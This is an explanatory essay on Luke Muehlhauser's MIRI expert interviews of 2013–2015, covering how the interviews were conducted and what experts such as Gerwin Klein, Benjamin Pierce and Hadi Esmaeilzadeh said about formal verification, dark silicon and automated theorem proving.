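# Luke Muehlhauser's expert interviews at MIRI, 2013–2015: interviewing as a way to do strategic research

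## What the interview series was and how an interview was made

Between July 2013 and early 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published about seventy interviews with specialists on its blog. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. Its mission is to help the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence turn out well. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, asked the questions. The interviewees included researchers who prove software correct, mathematicians, a neuroscientist who compares brains across species, and a retired Air Force colonel who knew how the United States responds to biological threats. A typical interview was about the expert's own work, and AI came up only if Muehlhauser asked about it.

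Before the MIRI series, Muehlhauser interviewed philosophers and scientists on a podcast he hosted, as he told Anissimov (2011) in *Interview with New MIRI Research Fellow Luke Muehlhauser*. Singularity 1 on 1, an interview show that had him as a guest, gave the podcast's name as "Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot". In 2012 he also began a set of interviews about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. These are not part of the MIRI series, and LessWrong's *Muehlhauser interview series on AGI* lists them separately.

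### The 2013 strategy

MIRI had spent earlier years on research, training in rational thinking and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. By April 2013 it had spun out the training and passed the conference to Singularity University. MIRI (2013) then explained its strategy for the year, which it had planned over three months with advice from more than twenty outsiders. It would put much less effort into public outreach, partly because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a newer center at Cambridge were taking on that work and had prestige MIRI could not match. It would also move its research toward mathematics.

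Three names for kinds of research run through everything MIRI wrote about the interviews:

- Friendly AI research is technical work on making a self-improving AI keep humane values. Most people now call it alignment research. MIRI split its open problems into "philosophy problems", which nobody could yet state crisply, and "math problems", which a mathematician could start on at once.
- Strategic research is work on how the future of AI is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it.
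- Expository research is the clear writing-up of what MIRI and its collaborators already knew but had left in conversations or mailing-list archives.

Muehlhauser called the line between strategic and expository research fuzzy, and a year later he merged the two under the name of strategic research.

In 2013 MIRI gave priority to the mathematics of Friendly AI. It planned little expository work and gave strategic research a minority of the research budget, for reasons that partly explain the interviews. MIRI thought few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to do good strategic research, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis was unwritten. Academics also tended to ignore such work because it was speculative and depended on assumptions they might not share. Mathematicians were easier to interest, since they could enjoy the problem without caring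 about AI risk. When MIRI posted a draft result, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

Interviews offered another way around this obstacle. A specialist in operating systems or brain anatomy could be useful without reading up on superintelligence or agreeing with MIRI about it. The specialist answered questions about a familiar subject, and Muehlhauser supplied the connection to AI, which took a few staff hours. MIRI probably did not have this in mind from the start, since the April strategy did not mention interviews and the first ones appeared three months later.

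### Goals, numbers and range

In the review of its 2013 research that MIRI published the next year, Muehlhauser gave five reasons for doing strategic and expository work of any kind, and attached examples to each:

- Testing MIRI's assumptions, and understanding people who might disagree with them. One example was the interview with the computer scientist Greg Morrisett on secure and reliable systems.
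- Learning new things that could inform what MIRI did. Here he named the interviews with Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on "dark silicon", the part of a chip that has to stay switched off to keep within its power limits, and with Josef Urban on machine learning and automated reasoning.
- Making it easier for other researchers to contribute, by doing a first small piece of work on a question or explaining how someone could study it.
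- Building relationships with researchers who might one day contribute. His example was "many of the interviews".
- Explaining small pieces of the case for MIRI's views, as in the interview with the philosopher Nick Beckstead on the importance of the far future.

Muehlhauser listed interviews under every goal except helping other researchers get started, for which he listed only papers and analyses. That seems right, since an interview records what one person knows, and explaining an open problem so that a stranger can start work on it takes a different sort of document. Building relationships differs from the other goals because an interview could achieve it even if the answers taught MIRI nothing. That goal gave Muehlhauser a reason to approach people for who they were as well as for what they could tell him.

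Muehlhauser counted 16 interviews with domain experts between July 1 and December 30, 2013, or 2.66 a month, and aimed for at least four a month in 2014. The count left out two very short interviews with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, and one transcribed conversation about effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. MIRI met the 2014 target, reporting 54 expert interviews for the year, an average of 4.5 a month. Muehlhauser's newsletters listed nine new interviews in March (Muehlhauser 2014, *Research Updates*), nine more in April and another twelve in May, which together made up more than half of the year's total. By early autumn, the number MIRI was announcing had fallen to four.

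The 54 may include four items that were not ordinary expert interviews. Early in 2014 MIRI posted transcripts of two strategy meetings with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in the same section of its blog as the interviews. The other two items were a transcript of a meeting with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, and an email discussion with Karnofsky that MIRI edited for publication. Muehlhauser listed such a conversation separately in the count for 2013, but the count for 2014 has no separate line for them. The four are therefore either missing from the totals or included in the 54, which would then contain 50 expert interviews.

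MIRI's archive has only two interviews from after September 2014. One is with Matthias Troyer, a computational physicist in Zürich. The other, apparently the last of the series, is with Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin who works on AI safety. If both are counted as 2015 interviews, the total is between 68 and 72. In May 2015 Muehlhauser announced that he was leaving for a research position at GiveWell, and he reminded readers of this in MIRI's June newsletter, *Grants and fundraisers*.

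MIRI began by interviewing people whose interests were close to its own. The first was James Miller, an economist who had written a book called *Singularity Rising*, followed by Roman Yampolskiy on AI safety engineering and then Beckstead. In 2014 the largest group of interviewees worked further from MIRI's concerns, on making software and machines reliable. Muehlhauser ran interviews with three of them in a row, Aaron Tomb of the software company Galois, Lennart Beringer of Princeton and Johann Schumann of NASA's Ames center. The subjects still varied widely, and on a single day in April MIRI (2014) published interviews with Suzana Herculano-Houzel on brain size and Martin Hilbert on how much information the world can hold.

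The table lists twelve interviewees from different fields. Muehlhauser said what he wanted from his interviews with Morrisett, Esmaeilzadeh and Urban. For the others, the last column is inferred from the interview's topic and, where possible, from the questions.

| Field | Interviewee and subject | What MIRI hoped to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Greg Morrisett, secure and reliable systems | Whether its own views on proof and security would survive an expert's scrutiny |
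| Software verification | Gerwin Klein, a proven operating-system kernel | How large and complex a program people can prove correct |
| Cyber-physical systems | André Platzer, verifying machines under computer control | Whether proofs can cover machines that act in the physical world |
| Computing hardware | Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, dark silicon | The prospects for Moore's law, the steady growth in transistors per chip |
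| Automated mathematics | Josef Urban, machine learning and automated reasoning | How well computers could find proofs |
| AGI | Ben Goertzel, AGI as a field | What state the field was in |
| Information statistics | Martin Hilbert, the world's information capacity | How much information technology the world has, and how fast it grows |
| Neuroscience | Suzana Herculano-Houzel, cognitive ability and brain size | How far intelligence depends on the size of the brain |
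| Brain emulation | Randal Koene, whole brain emulation | How feasible it is to copy a brain into software |
| Biological risk | Markus Schmidt, novel biotechnologies | How another field deals with dangerous technology |
| Futurism | Robin Hanson, serious futurism | Whether careful study of the far future is possible |
| Philosophy and computer science | Scott Aaronson, philosophical progress | How philosophical questions become technical ones |

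### The making of an interview

Gerwin Klein led the Australian team that in 2009 completed the first machine-checked proof of a general-purpose microkernel, the small core on which the rest of an operating system runs. This was an example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets a written specification. MIRI wanted to know what such proofs could do for AI, so Klein was an obvious person to interview. Other interviews followed from earlier ones. Muehlhauser began his interview with Benjamin Pierce, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, by recalling that he had already talked to Morrisett about SAFE, a project to design secure hardware and software from scratch. Pierce had worked on it too, and Muehlhauser wanted more detail.

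Muehlhauser did his reading before the interview. In his opening question to Klein, he quoted a forthcoming paper on the kernel, then asked how "micro" the microkernel was and which standard functions of a larger kernel it left out. An expert can answer that easily, and asking it shows that the interviewer knows the work. The second question, which was closer to MIRI's interests, was whether anyone would verify a program of that size if its designers had not planned for verification from the beginning. The third came from one of Muehlhauser's own blog posts. He asked whether verified programs ten thousand times larger would be easier or harder for engineers to understand than a Bayes net (a network of linked probabilities) of similar complexity, and added that Klein might think he was framing the issue badly.

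From there the questions moved toward AI. Muehlhauser quoted a 1999 prediction by a researcher named Levitt that robots in unpredictable surroundings would have to make decisions beyond what control theory could specify in advance, and asked Klein what he thought of it. The last of the seven questions was about promising steps over the next decade toward high-assurance AI, meaning AI for which there is strong evidence of safety. Not every interview followed this order. Emil Vassev was a software engineering researcher in Limerick who had worked with NASA. In *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Muehlhauser quoted one of Vassev's papers and went straight to a question related to MIRI's work. He described two "cultures" among AI researchers, one that builds a working system and makes it safe near the end, and another that designs for safety from the start, and asked which one Vassev belonged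 to.

Muehlhauser almost certainly conducted these interviews in writing. MIRI described its strategy meetings as recorded and transcribed but put no such note on the interviews, and the interviews themselves contain stronger evidence. Muehlhauser quoted one of Klein's earlier answers back to him with the words "You wrote that", and pointed out that Klein had named three ways of handling complexity but illustrated only two. The questions contain links, citations and, in Levitt's case, a three-paragraph block quotation, which Muehlhauser is unlikely to have read aloud. Two of Klein's answers start with the same two sentences, presumably because of a pasting error. Nearly all of the 2014 interviews had also begun in 2013 or early 2014, even those that came out much later, which fits an email exchange better than an hour's conversation. Some of the seventy may still have been spoken.

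Because the interviews were written, experts had time to think and look things up, and Muehlhauser could return to points they had skipped. Written answers also needed little editing, and the editing looks light. The published interviews kept Klein's repeated sentences and Vassev's "spate-explosion", a mistake for "state explosion", which makes large systems hard to check.

Muehlhauser placed a biography and four bullet points of highlights above the text of Klein's interview. He did the same for Platzer, of Carnegie Mellon University, in *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014), but the Pierce and Vassev interviews have only a biography. The highlights helped readers who would not read a few thousand words on kernels, and they also let Muehlhauser compare experts. One of Platzer's highlights is a doubt about Levitt's prediction, which Muehlhauser had also put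 to Klein. The finished interview then went on the blog with a title in the form "[name] on [subject]" and was announced in the next newsletter.

### Four ways of asking

Muehlhauser sometimes carried a question from one expert to the next. He asked Vassev how far the verification methods of the day could give probabilistic guarantees as well as deductive ones, so that a proof might show a property to be likely when it couldn't show it to be certain. He then told Klein about the question and asked for his view too. This time he made the question more precise by adding an example of a checking program that runs out of computing time before it can settle whether a system has some property, but reports that it is 80% confident. Klein had read Vassev's answer, praised it, and said he would approach the question from a different angle. His reply added new material, but because he had seen Vassev's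 answer, where the two agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had answered independently.

Muehlhauser also asked for numbers. Pierce's group could not verify the whole SAFE operating system, so it proved properties of simplified models and tested other parts on random inputs. In *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures*, Muehlhauser asked what "level of subjective confidence (betting odds)" this gave, compared with full verification, and said that a rough "gut guess" would do. Inviting a guess helps with academics, who can otherwise just answer that it depends. Pierce gave numbers, but on his own scale rather than as odds. A similar question to Vassev included sample figures, giving a space probe a 70% chance of success after testing alone and 90% with formal verification added. Sample figures make the question clearer but can bias the answer toward them, a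 risk that the question to Pierce avoided.

Pierce guessed at a rating for a verified system that was far above his rating for an unverified one. Muehlhauser replied that some people he had spoken to doubted that verification added much security, because so many failures come from dangers that nobody understood well enough to put into the specification. A proof that the system matches its specification doesn't protect against those dangers. He asked for Pierce's perspective. By attributing the objection to unnamed people, Muehlhauser could press an expert on the value of the expert's own field without arguing the point himself, and Pierce had to give reasons for the rating.

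The last technique was to ask what colleagues would say. Muehlhauser asked Pierce whether a complex system needs safety or security designed in "from the ground up", or whether its builders can aim at performance and patch it afterwards. This reworded the question about two cultures, but he also asked whether Pierce could guess the most common reply in his own subfield and in neighboring ones. Without that second part, an interview with one expert can't distinguish a consensus from a personal opinion. Pierce preferred not to guess and polled some friends. Most of them agreed with him that security is close to impossible to add later, and a few offered possible counterexamples, including the Apache web server. The poll was small and limited to friends, but it gave a rough idea of opinion in the field.

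## What the interviews on software verification and security taught

The largest group of interviews was about reliable software and machines. It included four of the nine interviews that Muehlhauser announced in March 2014: Robert Constable on programs that are correct by construction, Armando Tacchella on safety in future AI systems, David Cook on verification and accreditation, and John Ridgway on safety-critical systems.

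MIRI's leaders believed that an AI would be safe only if its developers designed it for safety from the beginning. Muehlhauser compared this with autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture than they would if the program only had to work. The interviews let him ask people who build such software whether they agreed and why.

### How Klein's team proved a kernel correct

An operating system's kernel runs with full control of the hardware, so a mistake in it can undo the security of every program that runs on it. Klein's kernel, seL4, has about 10,000 lines of C, while Linux has a few million lines of code. Klein told Muehlhauser that a mechanism went into the kernel only if it strictly needed privileged access to the hardware. Scheduling, virtual memory and message passing between programs went in, while device drivers, file systems and networking stayed outside as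 ordinary programs. seL4 also controls what each program can access, so a developer can confine a single driver, or a whole copy of Linux, to its own compartment.

The team designed seL4 with the proof in mind, partly to keep the cost of the proof down. Klein also thought this improved the design, because developers who count verification as part of the job lean toward designs in which it is obvious why the system works. His team found these designs more elegant as well as easier to prove correct. They sometimes conflicted with performance, and the team had to weigh the two.

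Unlike testing, a proof covers every input a program could receive. Klein's team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, then proved that the C code implements it correctly. Years later they used the same specification, without looking at the C code, to prove integrity, which means roughly that no program can change data it has no permission to change. The code can do only what the specification allows, so if nothing the specification allows breaks integrity, the code can't break it either. This argument works only for properties that this kind of abstraction preserves, such as integrity. The integrity proof took a twentieth of the effort of the original code proof.

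Klein thought this was how verification would reach larger systems. At first abstraction had been little help with seL4, because the parts of a microkernel depend closely on each other. Larger systems can be easier in this respect, since a verified kernel can keep their parts separate. His example was a device with a log that only one component may write to. Without such separation, engineers might have to prove that every other component able to write files leaves the log alone. Klein would put a small filter in front of the file system to block those components from writing to the log. The engineers then have to prove that the filter is correct and that nothing can bypass it.

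### Whether safety has to come first

In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's plans with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said he knew of no technique for turning a powerful AI made of arbitrary parts into a friendly one. Steinhardt was less convinced that safety had to be built in from the start. He thought that the more technical work is done on safety, the later developers can add it. Building it in from the start needs the least technical work but much more outreach, presumably because somebody has to persuade the builders.

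Amodei doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous if it contained a vision module made with ordinary statistical methods, whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky was mostly content with such a module as long as it only supplied beliefs about the world and ran on a well-understood algorithm. He worried about the part of an AI that chooses actions, and above all the part that changes the AI itself, where one error could permanently alter its goals. The two sides were therefore closer than they first sounded, and part of their remaining disagreement was about how much of an AI has to meet the stricter standard.

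Muehlhauser asked Klein a narrow version of the question, whether anyone would verify a program of seL4's size that nobody had designed for verification. Klein thought it possible but much more expensive, and therefore unlikely for the time being. He had heard this called "post-mortem verification" and also thought it undesirable, because if the proof reveals a serious problem after the rest of the design is fixed, there may be little anyone can do about it.

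Pierce noted that quite a few people in the field use "high assurance" only for software whose developers considered safety or security from day one, which by definition rules out adding it later. He therefore took the term to mean very good resistance to break-ins and catastrophic failure, and told Muehlhauser that this too is extremely difficult to retrofit. He gave the example of Unison, a program he had helped write that synchronizes files between two machines. Its specification required that when the program stops, every part of both file systems is either fully up to date or exactly as it was before. Because the program can stop at any time, if someone kills it or the network drops, this condition has to hold at every moment. The programmers had to add precautions throughout the code, such as building each new file in a temporary location and moving it into place in a single step. Pierce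 thought that finding all those places afterwards would have been nearly impossible.

The friends Pierce polled mostly agreed. Of the exceptions they proposed, he discussed SELinux, which adds stricter access rules to Linux. SELinux does nothing about flaws in the Linux kernel, so it is no better than ordinary Linux against attacks on the kernel. But he had heard that it can protect web applications very well against attacks that arrive through web requests. If so, developers can retrofit security against a particular kind of attack even when they can't make the whole system secure.

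MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) quotes Morrisett as saying that redesigning and rewriting a system will almost always improve security more than "bolt-on approaches" do. This is a weaker claim than saying bolt-on approaches can't be good enough. Vassev told Muehlhauser that both cultures have their place, depending on how much safety matters, but that he leaned toward designing for safety from the start. He reasoned that an AI controlling a machine can use only the functions the machine has, so it can't make up for the designers leaving out a way to detect or respond to a hazard.

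Muehlhauser named Kathleen Fisher as an example of the design-first culture. MIRI published an interview with her on January 10, 2014. She was a program manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, where her program, HACMS, tried to build military systems, including autonomous vehicles, that were much harder to hack. According to SoS-VO's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, the program took a "clean-slate" approach, in which tools would generate code from a formal specification, along with a proof that the code was correct.

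Muehlhauser did not put the question directly to Constable or to Platzer, but both described work that bears on it. Constable, a computer scientist at Cornell, explained an extreme form of designing for correctness in Muehlhauser (2014), in *Robert Constable on correct-by-construction programming*. Most programming languages have types, which tell the compiler that a value is, say, a whole number. In a rich enough language, a type can state the whole task. Constable's example was splitting a number into primes:

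(n : N++) → (lst : List[Prime × Nat] where n = prod(lst))

The program takes any whole number above 1 and returns a list of primes, each paired with a power, such that the primes raised to those powers multiply to give that number. For 24,750 it returns (2,1), (3,2), (5,3) and (11,1), since 2 × 9 × 125 × 11 = 24,750. If the program passes the type checker, it can't return a wrong factorization. Constable's group had also used the approach beyond textbook exercises, for a protocol that keeps the computers in a database system in agreement.

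Platzer's cases give mixed evidence on post-mortem verification. He told Muehlhauser about a robot for surgery at the base of the skull, whose developers had followed best practice and checked its controllers closely. They had second thoughts and went to a laboratory at Johns Hopkins, where a collaborator of Platzer's used his group's verification tool, KeYmaera, to find and fix two subtle flaws, one of them a timing error caused by the machine's inertia. Post-mortem verification worked here, at least on a system small enough for the team to change.

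His other case shows how a patch can fix the failure people have seen and miss one they haven't thought of. Somebody had built a controller for a ground robot without verification, assuming that obstacles stand still, and the robot sometimes hit them. Platzer's group advised allowing for moving obstacles. The robot still collided, because its software treated walls as stationary and didn't allow for something coming quickly around a corner from behind one. Platzer's own controller already handled this, although nobody had put corners into its model, because the proof only worked for a controller that was careful near places it couldn't see behind. This caution had led his postdocs to complain a month earlier that it avoided narrow doorways.

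The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Morrisett and Pierce co-wrote *Preliminary Design of the SAFE Platform*, which describes another clean-slate design, with DeHon, Karel and colleagues. Fisher told Iskander (2018), in *Professor Kathleen Fisher*, that her idea for HACMS came partly from seL4, and Klein's group took part in HACMS. These people had also chosen careers in building systems to be reliable from the start. According to Muehlhauser, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to belonged to the other culture, so a fair test would have included more of them.

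The answers also fit Steinhardt's position better than they first appear to. Klein's main objection to late verification was its cost, which he expected to fall as techniques improved, and that view is close to Steinhardt's sliding scale. Klein's objection about unfixable designs is more of a problem for Steinhardt, because better proof techniques don't make a finished system easier to change.

### What a proof leaves out

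Pierce gave a score of 1 to a well-engineered, heavily used system with no proofs, and 8 to a fully verified operating system. He put a finished version of SAFE, with proofs about models of its core and random testing of some larger parts, at about 4. The group's most interesting proof showed that a program's secret inputs could not influence its public outputs on a simplified version of the hardware. Pierce's scores are gut feelings that nobody can convert into the probability of a break-in, but they suggest he thought partial proof and testing could deliver a good part of the benefit for much less work.

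He stopped at 8 because every proof rests on assumptions. A proof about software assumes that the hardware behaves correctly, which it might not if the attacker has "a hair dryer and physical access to the CPU". Going above 8 would require some assurance that the damage stays limited when an assumption fails. SAFE's designers therefore tried to keep the code with unlimited privileges as small as possible.

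Pierce also answered skeptics who say that most security failures come from dangers missing from the specification. Writing a specification makes someone think carefully about at least some of what the system should do, and trying to prove that the code meets it exposes mistakes in both. That is a good reason to expect fewer gaps, though some may remain.

Platzer described the same limit by distinguishing verification, which checks whether the engineers built the system right, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. He was working on a collision avoidance system for aircraft, where the most important goal, no collisions, is about as clear as a goal can be. The designers still had to decide how to discourage unnecessary maneuvers and how to model the pilots' responses, and Platzer had seen an interim version that was mathematically "optimal" but that nobody would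 want. Vassev, asked about a self-driving car that must never injure a pedestrian, replaced that requirement with a list of situations and responses, such as slowing to 20 miles an hour near a school. Engineers can prove that a car follows such rules, but the rules cover only the situations their writers thought of. Vassev added that the formal methods of the time could not yet express ethics, feelings or cultural differences. Steinhardt said more generally, in a conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) published, that researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program meets its formal requirements, but that finding requirements that match what people want was much harder.

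Klein borrowed a distinction from John Rushby, a researcher at SRI, between the chance that a system is correct and uncertainty about the world around it. A perfect program can still fail because a part wears out or somebody destroys the machine. Verification affects only the chance that the system is correct, so Klein thought it might not be worth much for a system that even the best design could get right only half the time.

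For MIRI's subject, the most important limit of verification is that it can't cover behavior nobody can anticipate. Klein pointed out that a self-driving car doesn't have to predict everything. It only needs to recognize that something is in its path and that it should stop, whether that thing is an animal or a child. A system that reasons for itself could be safe if engineers could show that its reasoning was sound and explore what it would conclude in the situations they expect. But if its behavior is truly unexpected, by definition nobody can verify that it is safe, and people would have to deal with it more as they deal with other people.

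### The small verified core

In the conversation with Steinhardt, on January 21, 2014, Muehlhauser described how verification might work for an advanced AI. People would formally verify a relatively small core, and around it the AI could use any methods that worked for vision, movement, and even much of its planning. He compared this to seL4, which runs unverified drivers on top of a verified kernel. He thought that in a couple of decades the core might be a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4 and make the AI's main decisions. MIRI posted the Klein interview after this conversation, so Muehlhauser may have taken the comparison from Klein's papers or from answers he had already received.

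Klein suggested a more modest design, called a simplex architecture, in which a complex controller drives the vehicle while a simple, verified one monitors it. If the vehicle leaves its safe limits, the simple controller takes over and, for example, flies a drone home. It only has to detect danger and respond in a fixed way, whereas Muehlhauser's core would have to make good decisions. MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014) describes something closer to Muehlhauser's idea. Fisher studied systems with a separate module for high-level decisions. From talking to engineers, he thought such designs were becoming more common in the aerospace and car industries, but he was not sure about robotics.

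The picture has two weaknesses. Muehlhauser acknowledged the first, that a verified core leaves open what values the AI should have. The second has become more serious since 2014. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that use the same learned parameters to perceive and to decide, so they have no small decision module to verify. A simple outside monitor like Klein's is easier to add to such a system.

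MIRI also used the interviews in its writing. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, an introduction that first appeared on its blog, recommends extending clean-slate work like HACMS and SAFE, mentions simplex architectures as a fail-safe, and quotes Klein's remark that anything that makes a system easier to think about helps to verify it. It also cites *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (Muehlhauser 2014), an interview with a founder of that field who knew of earlier successes, to argue that people can work on safety long before a technology exists. But it explains that MIRI would not build on the formal verification literature itself, preferring mathematical models of what a safe AI should be like, where far fewer people were working. The interviews gave MIRI examples and vocabulary, but there is little sign that they changed its research agenda.

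### Klein's forecasts and AI-written proofs

Klein said that verifying code not designed for verification might become practical in five to ten years, between 2019 and 2024. He also hoped for tools that generate both code and its proof from a specification, which could make high-assurance systems much cheaper. Constable expected verification to stay too expensive for widespread industrial use for another decade. He thought machine learning would eventually guide computers to proofs, which conventional tools would check.

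*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) provides the best evidence on these forecasts. In a project with a partner called Theorem, Anthropic's language model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The seL4 proof had taken 20 person-years. The libraries already existed, so this was the post-mortem verification that Klein thought unlikely in 2014. He was right that verification would become practical, but this evidence suggests his forecast was about two years too early. Claude sometimes found and patched bugs before completing a proof, which weakens his objection that problems found late are hard to fix. The objection may still hold for a flaw in the basic design of a large system.

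The method suits new programs best because the specification comes first. It is less relevant to Klein's forecast about post-mortem verification, where the code already exists and someone has to work out what it was meant to do.

In late 2025 Kathleen Fisher and Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services discussed AI and formal methods on *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host called their field underappreciated but increasingly important. That fits Constable's expectation that verification would spread slowly through industry, though one host's remark is weak evidence.

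The specification is still the hard part. The Cambridge lecture warns that a proof shows only that the code matches the specification, and that people find specifications hard to write. AI can help by translating ordinary language into formal requirements, but someone still has to judge whether the translation matches what they meant. The difficulty that Steinhardt and Vassev described still applies to specifying an AI's values. The LessWrong post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, which favors formal methods, explicitly disavows the idea of writing alignment into a specification and proving that the AI meets it.

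## What the interviews on computing hardware, automated mathematics and forecasting taught

MIRI also wanted facts about when advanced AI might arrive, which depends partly on how quickly computers get faster and how well they can reason. In late 2013, Muehlhauser interviewed Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, who studied the limits of computer chips, and Josef Urban, who worked on programs that prove theorems. Both made forecasts with numbers and deadlines, so their forecasts are easier to check than most predictions about AI.

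### Dark silicon

Until the mid-2000s, each new manufacturing process gave chipmakers smaller transistors that also used less power. Robert Dennard formalized the rule behind this in 1974. Esmaeilzadeh, who had recently joined Georgia Tech, explained it to Muehlhauser in *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*. Each new process multiplied a transistor's length and width by 1/√2, or about 0.7. That halved its area, so a chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors. They could also switch 40% faster, and each used half as much power, so the whole chip used no more power than before.

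After Dennard scaling ended, manufacturers could still double the number of transistors on a chip, but the power per transistor no longer fell as fast as its area. If, say, the power per transistor fell by only a quarter, running twice as many would take 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 times the power. If the chip couldn't get rid of the extra heat, a third of its transistors would have to stay off as dark silicon.

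The industry had by then turned to multicore chips, partly for the same reason. Such a chip has several simpler or slower processors, called cores, in place of a single fast one, and many people expected chips with thousands of cores. In *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) modeled how much speed the extra cores could add. Both power and the programs themselves limited the gain. If a share s of a program has to run one step at a time, n cores can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/(s + (1 − s)/n), which is Amdahl's law. With 64 cores, a program that is 1% sequential runs at most 39 times faster, and one that is 10% sequential runs less than 9 times faster.

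Esmaeilzadeh gave Muehlhauser two projections for the next ten years, both for programs that divide well among cores. Multicore chips would become 7.9 times faster (23% a year) under highly optimistic assumptions, and 3.7 times faster (14% a year) under assumptions he considered realistic. He also mentioned a gap of "24x" between the projections and the historical trend. He apparently got this by subtracting 7.9 from 32, the factor that doubling every two years gives over ten years. He expected that more than half of a chip might be dark in less than a decade.

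All of this assumed no breakthrough in manufacturing or chip design. Muehlhauser asked how likely one was, and Esmaeilzadeh replied that he had seen nothing ready to replace large-scale silicon manufacturing. For keeping up the growth in computing per dollar, he put his hopes in two changes to how chips work:

- Specialized hardware does a narrower range of tasks with much less energy. A circuit designed for a single application can be orders of magnitude more efficient than a general-purpose processor, but nobody could design one for every application. He therefore favored programmable accelerators, and gave graphics processors (GPUs) as an example.
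- Approximate hardware saves energy by allowing small errors in work that tolerates them, such as image processing or web search. His group had designed an accelerator that replaced a heavily used piece of ordinary code with a neural network.

For general-purpose processors, the forecast that multicore growth would not last looks right. The computer architect John Hennessy (2020) dated the multicore era to 2005–2017 and argued that it had to end because Dennard scaling had ended. But his argument is much the same as Esmaeilzadeh's, so it supports the direction of the forecast more than the figures of 7.9 and 3.7. In 2023 the conference that had published the dark silicon paper included an invited retrospective on it, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues' *RETROSPECTIVE*, in a collection covering 25 years, which is evidence of the paper's influence rather than its accuracy.

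The prediction about dark area is harder to score, because designers can avoid leaving transistors permanently off. They can fill the space with memory, which needs less power, or with special-purpose circuits that run only some of the time.

Accelerators matter more for AI, since developers now train large neural networks mainly on GPUs and similar chips, which do many simple calculations in parallel and often use low-precision numbers. These chips fit Esmaeilzadeh's bet on specialization well and his bet on approximation loosely. He had wanted to use neural networks to speed up ordinary programs, whereas the industry mostly built accelerators to run neural networks. The 3.7 figure covered only general-purpose multicore chips, so anyone at MIRI who had taken it as the growth in computing available to AI would have been misled.

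### A second opinion on hardware

In 2014 Muehlhauser asked Erik DeBenedictis of Sandia National Laboratories some of the same questions. He began with reversible computing, a way to avoid the heat that a computer gives off when it destroys information. He had already discussed it with Michael Frank, who thought it promising but short of money and researchers. DeBenedictis agreed, and predicted a demonstration within a few years but no wide use by 2030 (Muehlhauser 2014, *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*).

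DeBenedictis expected dark silicon to slow the growth of computing per dollar. He estimated that powering a computer over its lifetime already cost about as much as buying it, so cheaper transistors would help little unless they also used less energy. Muehlhauser objected that computing per dollar had stayed on trend until at least early 2011, although people had known about dark silicon since 2010 or earlier. DeBenedictis answered that multicore chips had kept the figure rising, even though most software still did not use the extra cores.

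Muehlhauser then asked for forecasts for 2030, preferably as ranges that DeBenedictis was 70% sure of. DeBenedictis started from Titan, a supercomputer that did 181 million calculations a second for each dollar it cost. He expected energy efficiency to improve by a factor of 25 and better designs to add a factor of 4, for a total improvement of 100 times, to about 18 billion calculations a second per dollar. Machines specialized for AI might improve by a factor of 1,000, to 181 billion. 2030 is still several years away, and because DeBenedictis gave single numbers rather than ranges, it will be hard to say how large an error should count against him.

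He expected an AI machine to need an unconventional computer. His first example was something like a GPU with special data types and data layout, which is a fair description of current AI chips.

DeBenedictis also gave some evidence about his own industry's forecasts. Since 2005 he had been a member of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which set out the industry's expectations. The 2003 edition projected processor clock rates of 22.9 GHz for 2013 and 33.4 GHz for 2015. The actual rate in 2014 was 4.0 GHz, so the projections were about seven times too high. The 2007 edition accounted for the move to multicore but was still too high by a factor of two. The dark silicon study used projections from the same roadmap, which may help explain why Esmaeilzadeh's early measurements suggested that even his study had been too optimistic.

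### Automated mathematics

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof somebody has written in a formal language, while an automated theorem prover searches for the proof itself. In *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning*, Muehlhauser asked Urban, then at Radboud University in the Netherlands, what provers could and could not do. Urban described two rather different successes.

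The first was in narrow areas of algebra, where provers had solved open problems with proofs thousands of steps long. The best-known case was the Robbins conjecture, which a program proved in 1996. An expert often had to reformulate the problem and adjust the search.

Provers could also fill in small steps in large formal libraries. Urban's main example was Flyspeck, a project to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says how to pack equal balls as densely as possible. Formalizing the proof had taken about 20 person-years. Provers could automatically prove 47% of Flyspeck's roughly 14,000 lemmas, and 40% of those in Mizar, a library mathematicians had been building for decades. People still had to state each lemma formally, and the lemma had to follow fairly easily from others already in the library.

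Urban said provers were held back by relying too much on brute-force search and by being unable to read mathematics as people write it. He addressed the first problem with machine learning. For each new theorem, a learned model selected earlier results that looked relevant, and a prover tried to build a proof from them. Each successful proof became training data, which improved later selections and led to more proofs. The first version of this method proved about 14% of Mizar's theorems in 2003, according to Urban's *Learning-Assisted Theorem Proving and Formalization*, so he had ten years of measurements by the time of the interview.

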